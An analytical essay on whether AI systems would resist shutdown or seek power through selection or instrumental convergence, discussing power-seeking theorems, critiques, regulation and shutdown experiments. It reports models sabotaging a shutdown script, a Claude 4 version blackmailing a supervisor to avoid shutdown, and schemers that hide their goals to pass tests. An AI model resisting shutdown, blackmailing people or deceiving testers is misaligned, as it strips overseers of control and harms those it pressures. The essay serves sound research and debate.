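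In November, OpenAI described its new arrangements for research, use by its own staff and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models are now trained without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model getting online. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

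Thirty-five seconds is quick, but it is measured from the order, so the total delay also depends on how soon somebody notices a problem. Halting a job on OpenAI's computers would not delete a copy that had already reached someone else's computers. The system is therefore much better suited to preventing an unauthorised chain than to ending one.

People are also doing less to make new variants. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, although about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures how much people help make variants, not how much they control selection. If it fell to zero, managers could still decide which models to release, but they would know less about the models they were choosing between.

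Developers who release a model's weights give up control over everyone else's copies. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them, so a fault discovered later may persist around the world in copies and in models derived from them. People are still doing the selecting, as Boudry says, but no single person or company could reverse it.

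American states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports, according to The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Regulators can use the frameworks, reports and audits to judge how well a company controls its models, but these measures do not restrict who may copy the models.

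International commitments are weaker. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

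## Selection compared with instrumental convergence

Many writers on AI risk worry mainly about a system that is dangerous the first time anyone runs it. Controls on copying would do little about such a system, and these writers don't need natural selection to explain it. Boudry and Friederich start from an argument by optimists such as the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who say that people want dominance because they evolved, and AI systems did not evolve. One reply is that AI systems undergo selection too. The other is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

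### The argument from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. As a series of steps, the argument is:

1. An advanced AI will have goals and will choose the actions it expects to serve them.
2. Intelligence is compatible with almost any goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis), so the AI's goals may have little to do with human welfare.
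3. For a wide range of goals and situations, the same few means would make success more likely.
4. Therefore many AIs will probably pursue those means.
5. People could switch the AI off or change its goals, and they use resources that it could use.
6. Therefore a sufficiently capable AI will probably try to take control away from people, unless its designers prevent this.

*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) lists the means that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind as staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The robot has a reason to stay on even if it has no survival instinct and nobody ever copies it.

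Bostrom treats step 4 as a consequence of step 3, but something can be useful without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many of his aims, yet he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To reach step 6, the argument has to show that many AIs would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

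### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of the argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and always acts optimally. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

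Here $R$ is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) is the weight the agent gives each step's reward relative to the previous step's. $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

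If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off for good has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The theorems are then proved by counting reward functions. Suppose the agent cares about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of ten final states, one of which is "off". If we assign any ten different rewards to these states in every possible order, "off" gets the highest reward in a tenth of the orders, and the optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths. In the general versions, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

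Gaining power isn't always optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move keeps three final states within reach and another keeps only two. With random rewards, the second move is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the first is usually a detour.

The theorems assume an optimal agent that can observe the whole state of a finite world, whereas real AI systems rarely act optimally and see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

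Thorstad's objection to the counting method is harder to answer. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If there are 91 final states in Dreamland and nine elsewhere, the same counting implies that 91% of rearrangements favour Dreamland. If that is a good prediction, we can make AI safe by adding enough dream states. If it is a bad prediction because a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much alike, then counting does not predict behaviour in the original problem either.

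An agent also acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, but their number doesn't make it more likely that he could easily have become a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Counting rearrangements is a reasonable starting point if we know nothing about where a system's goals came from, but we know something about how a trained system got its goals, so the dispute is about how well training works.

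Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers can differ from its behaviour, as Claude Mythos 5's did in the simulated security tests.

### If an AI's goals were random

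Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should treat an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, and asks what rationality alone would then make it do. If the AI chooses once between two options, such as survival and shutdown, it is equally likely to choose either, because random goals are as likely to favour one as the other.

With three or more options, the AI is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Let $D(W)$ be how much it wants outcome $W$, and $P_A(W)$ the probability of $W$ if it does $A$. The expected value of $A$ is $\sum_W P_A(W)D(W)$. If our uncertainty about each $D(W)$ follows the same bell curve, independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then our uncertainty about the value of $A$ has standard deviation

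$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This is $\sigma$ for an act with one certain outcome and $\sigma/10$ for an act with 100 equally likely outcomes. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst option.

Gallow also finds that when decisions come in sequence, the AI is biased towards keeping its present desires and towards options that leave it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

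The biases can conflict over shutdown. Suppose an AI can shut down or follow one of three plans that involve staying on. If the outcome of every option is certain, shutdown is best with probability 25%. If each plan for staying on could instead end in any of 100 equally likely ways, while the outcome of shutdown remains certain, the probability rises to 47%. In a comment on his paper, Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

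One reply is that nobody is totally ignorant of what AI systems will want. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that Gallow's result assumes such ignorance, though they accept that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. Another reply doesn't assume random goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goals are, but concedes that unless the size of the effect is known, this is "an incentive, not a prediction". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth in it but probably doesn't predict much, because we often can't rank options by power without knowing the agent's goals. The paper adds that the thesis is likely to be more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because that much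 power would serve almost any goal.

Gallow finds support for one drive, goal preservation, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal.

Critics also doubt that AI systems have the kind of goal the argument assumes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the argument treats an intelligent agent as pursuing one overriding goal, although evolved agents such as people don't work that way. Estep compares the goals in a language model to the water in a river, because each user brings a new goal. This is a strong objection to the idea that today's models have been secretly pursuing one plan since training. But an agent that spends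 a week on a task has a goal for that week, and switching it off before it finishes would frustrate that goal.

### The two arguments applied to shutdown

| | Selection among deployed systems | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A population that varies in the trait and passes it on | One capable planner with a goal that the trait would serve |
| Where the trait comes from | Some systems have it, for whatever reason, and leave more copies | The system works out that it would help |
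| How long it takes | A few rounds of copying for a large advantage, hundreds for a small one | No longer than it takes to build a good enough planner |
| What would refute it | Systems with the trait leave no more successors than similar systems without it | Capable planners don't use the trait even when it would clearly serve their goals |
| Remedy | Control copying, and stop rewarding the trait | Design goals that the trait doesn't serve, and limit what the system can do |

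Suppose operators retire 5% of the AI systems that resist shutdown each month and 10% of the others, and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors. The ratio of resisters to other systems then grows by 5.6% a month, and resisters go from 1% of the population to half in about seven years. If operators retire resisters more often than other systems, the trait becomes less common.

Instrumental convergence predicts resistance in the first agent that can foresee shutdown and act to prevent it, provided that its goals favour resisting. Suppose the agent values finishing its task at 10 and obeying a shutdown request at 4, and resistance would work nine times in ten. Resisting is worth 9 on average, which is more than 4, so the agent resists. If it values obeying at 12, it complies no matter how capable it is, because resisting is worth at most 10.

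*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the condition more exact. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about what happens after the shutdown button is or isn't pressed, and doesn't care whether it interfered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on to what it expects after shutdown, and will try to cause shutdown if its preference is the opposite. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to continue its task unless someone asks it to stop.

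The two arguments also predict different patterns. If selection is responsible, resistance should become more common over successive rounds and be most common among the kinds of system that operators have kept longest. If the AI's goals are responsible, the same system should resist when shutdown would interrupt its task and comply when the task is finished.

### The shutdown experiments

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research ran the best-known tests of this kind. As Thorstad describes them, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the model fetched one at a time. Partway through, they warned the model that fetching the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models usually found a way to keep answering problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown almost ended this resistance in two of them, but the third,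 Grok 4, still resisted in most runs. Its resistance nearly disappeared only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three models clearer instructions. The resistance disappeared when they told the models to shut themselves down by continuing to fetch problems. It also disappeared when they said the shutdown was meant to wipe each model and replace it with a more capable one.

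The second change is especially informative because a model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist once it knew that the shutdown was permanent. The models behaved more as if they had been trying to do what the user wanted but were unsure whether that meant finishing the problems or stopping. This fits a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which an agent works around an obstacle to its assigned task, but it is evidence against a general drive for self-preservation in these models. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, so the results provide little evidence about a model whose actions would lead to catastrophe.

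The experiments provide little evidence about selection among deployed systems. Nobody measured whether models that resist shutdown stay in service longer or influence more of the models that come after them, and a single set of tests can't show that a trait is spreading.

Some writers prefer a third explanation, imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive and machines refusing to be switched off. In another experiment, a version of Claude 4 found fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It threatened to reveal the affair. Boudry attributes apparent deception and blackmail of this kind largely to the models' skill at continuing a story, and Estep sees no compelling evidence that self-preservation in these models is more than mimicry.

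Imitation explains the blackmail better than it explains the maths test, because the maths test is much less like a story. It also fits poorly with the DeepMind result, because in fiction, being told that a better machine will replace you is the sort of news that comes before a rebellion. But imitation wouldn't make the behaviour harmless, because a model that acts out a blackmail plot with real email accounts is still blackmailing someone.

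### Selection inside training

Selection can also act on a model before anyone deploys it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a model's behaviour as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a cleaning robot grab any rubbish in front of it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions and weakens others, so a pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that gets it strengthened.

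Three quite different sorts of motivation could do equally well in such training:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, such as a world full of paperclips, and seeks high reward because that will get it deployed with its influence intact.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing software tests in one setting and pleasing a grader in another, that together earn high reward.

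All three can behave identically during training and very differently afterwards. The schemer is the most worrying, because power would help with almost any long-term aim. Instrumental convergence therefore explains why a schemer would seek reward in training and power later, while selection explains why training might not remove the schemer.

Unlike market selection, this kind of selection acts on competing patterns within one network, and weight updates take the place of copying. The reward determines which pattern wins, so a pattern could take over even if customers would hate it. This could also happen fast. If each update raised the odds of one pattern over another by 1%, the pattern would go from 1% of the influence to 99% in 924 updates, which could fit into a single training run.

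Training may explain the maths results better than either the market or a general wish to survive. If developers reward models for finishing tasks, they may strengthen a habit of working around interruptions. Testing saved versions of one model from different stages of training could check this. Imitation would be the more likely source if the model already resisted interruption after learning from human text, and reward would be more likely if the resistance grew during reinforcement learning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses saved versions of the open model OLMo-3 to do this, scoring their answers on six kinds of convergent behaviour. It measures what models write, which is weaker evidence than what they do.

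Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to produce whatever would earn the most reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward, so training never reinforces those cheats. Developers also test models and change the training if they dislike the results. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals itself, but a schemer may refuse in order to be deployed. Testing can therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave the competent schemers, as in the earlier example of inspectors and hidden carriers.

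A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. An AI that thinks about its own motives may change them, and the post says this could matter more than anything else. It also predicts that motives will keep changing after deployment, as AI systems share memories and learn from one another.

### Whether selection is the better-proven mechanism

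Boudry finds it strange that most writers on AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, which he calls "weak and speculative", rather than Darwinian selection, "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures". In Quillette, he objects that convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

He is right about selection's record, but that record comes from populations in which nobody chose what reproduced. He himself holds that people still choose which AI systems to copy, so the record would apply to AI only if people stopped making that choice.

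The evidence for instrumental convergence is harder to assess. People with all sorts of aims want money, but people also evolved, so their behaviour can't show whether selection or convergence is the explanation. Artificial agents are better evidence. Turner and colleagues mention that in Atari video games, avoiding death helps an agent whether it wants to finish the game or only to see new things. Nobody had to breed such agents for survival, although training does select whatever earns reward. Avoiding death in a game is still far from disempowering humanity, and Boudry is right that nobody has demonstrated that convergence would lead an agent to do that.

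He and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of circularity, since an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. This objection has less force against instrumental convergence. Estep makes a similar complaint about Omohundro and Bostrom, saying that their reasoning presupposes either some self-interest or a fixed goal, but a fixed goal need not be selfish. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Claude 3 Opus sometimes schemes on behalf of values related to animal welfare. Whether or not the model cares about animals in any deep sense, it was not trying to protect itself for its own sake.

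Instrumental convergence could therefore help Hendrycks avoid the circularity. An AI with an unselfish long-term goal might hide that goal to stay in use, and if hiding it worked, developers would copy the AI more. The AI would then be selfish in the sense that matters to a selection argument, whatever its motive. But the repaired argument rests on the premises about goals and planning that Boudry finds weak, so it can no longer be considered better proven than the argument from instrumental convergence.

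### How the two could reinforce each other

A planner can supply the variant that selection needs. Blind evolution might take many generations to produce a complicated way of avoiding removal, while a capable AI might work one out during a single task. If one system in 100 did so, passed the trait on and was copied 50% more often than the others, systems with the trait would make up half the population after about 12 rounds of copying.

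Selection can in turn produce the kind of agent that instrumental convergence applies to. Customers who pay for AI that finishes long projects without supervision encourage developers to build systems that plan ahead and get around obstacles. Estep's point that language models have no lasting goal would then become less reassuring with each generation of models, even if no customer wanted an AI that resists shutdown.

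Selection and instrumental convergence can also work against each other, at least on the surface. If operators promptly replace any system that resists shutdown, an AI that wants its goals to survive has a reason to comply. Operators would see less resistance, but some of the compliance would last only while the AI expected to be caught resisting. They would learn more from a test in which resistance looked both safe and useful to the model.

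AI systems could also gain power without any drive of their own, which Estep calls instrumental succession. Companies already guard their models against theft and interference, improve them, and buy them more chips and electricity, all for ordinary commercial reasons. People thus give the AI most of the means on Omohundro's list, and they also hand over more and more decisions to it. Someone who looked for power-seeking only in the models' own behaviour would miss this.
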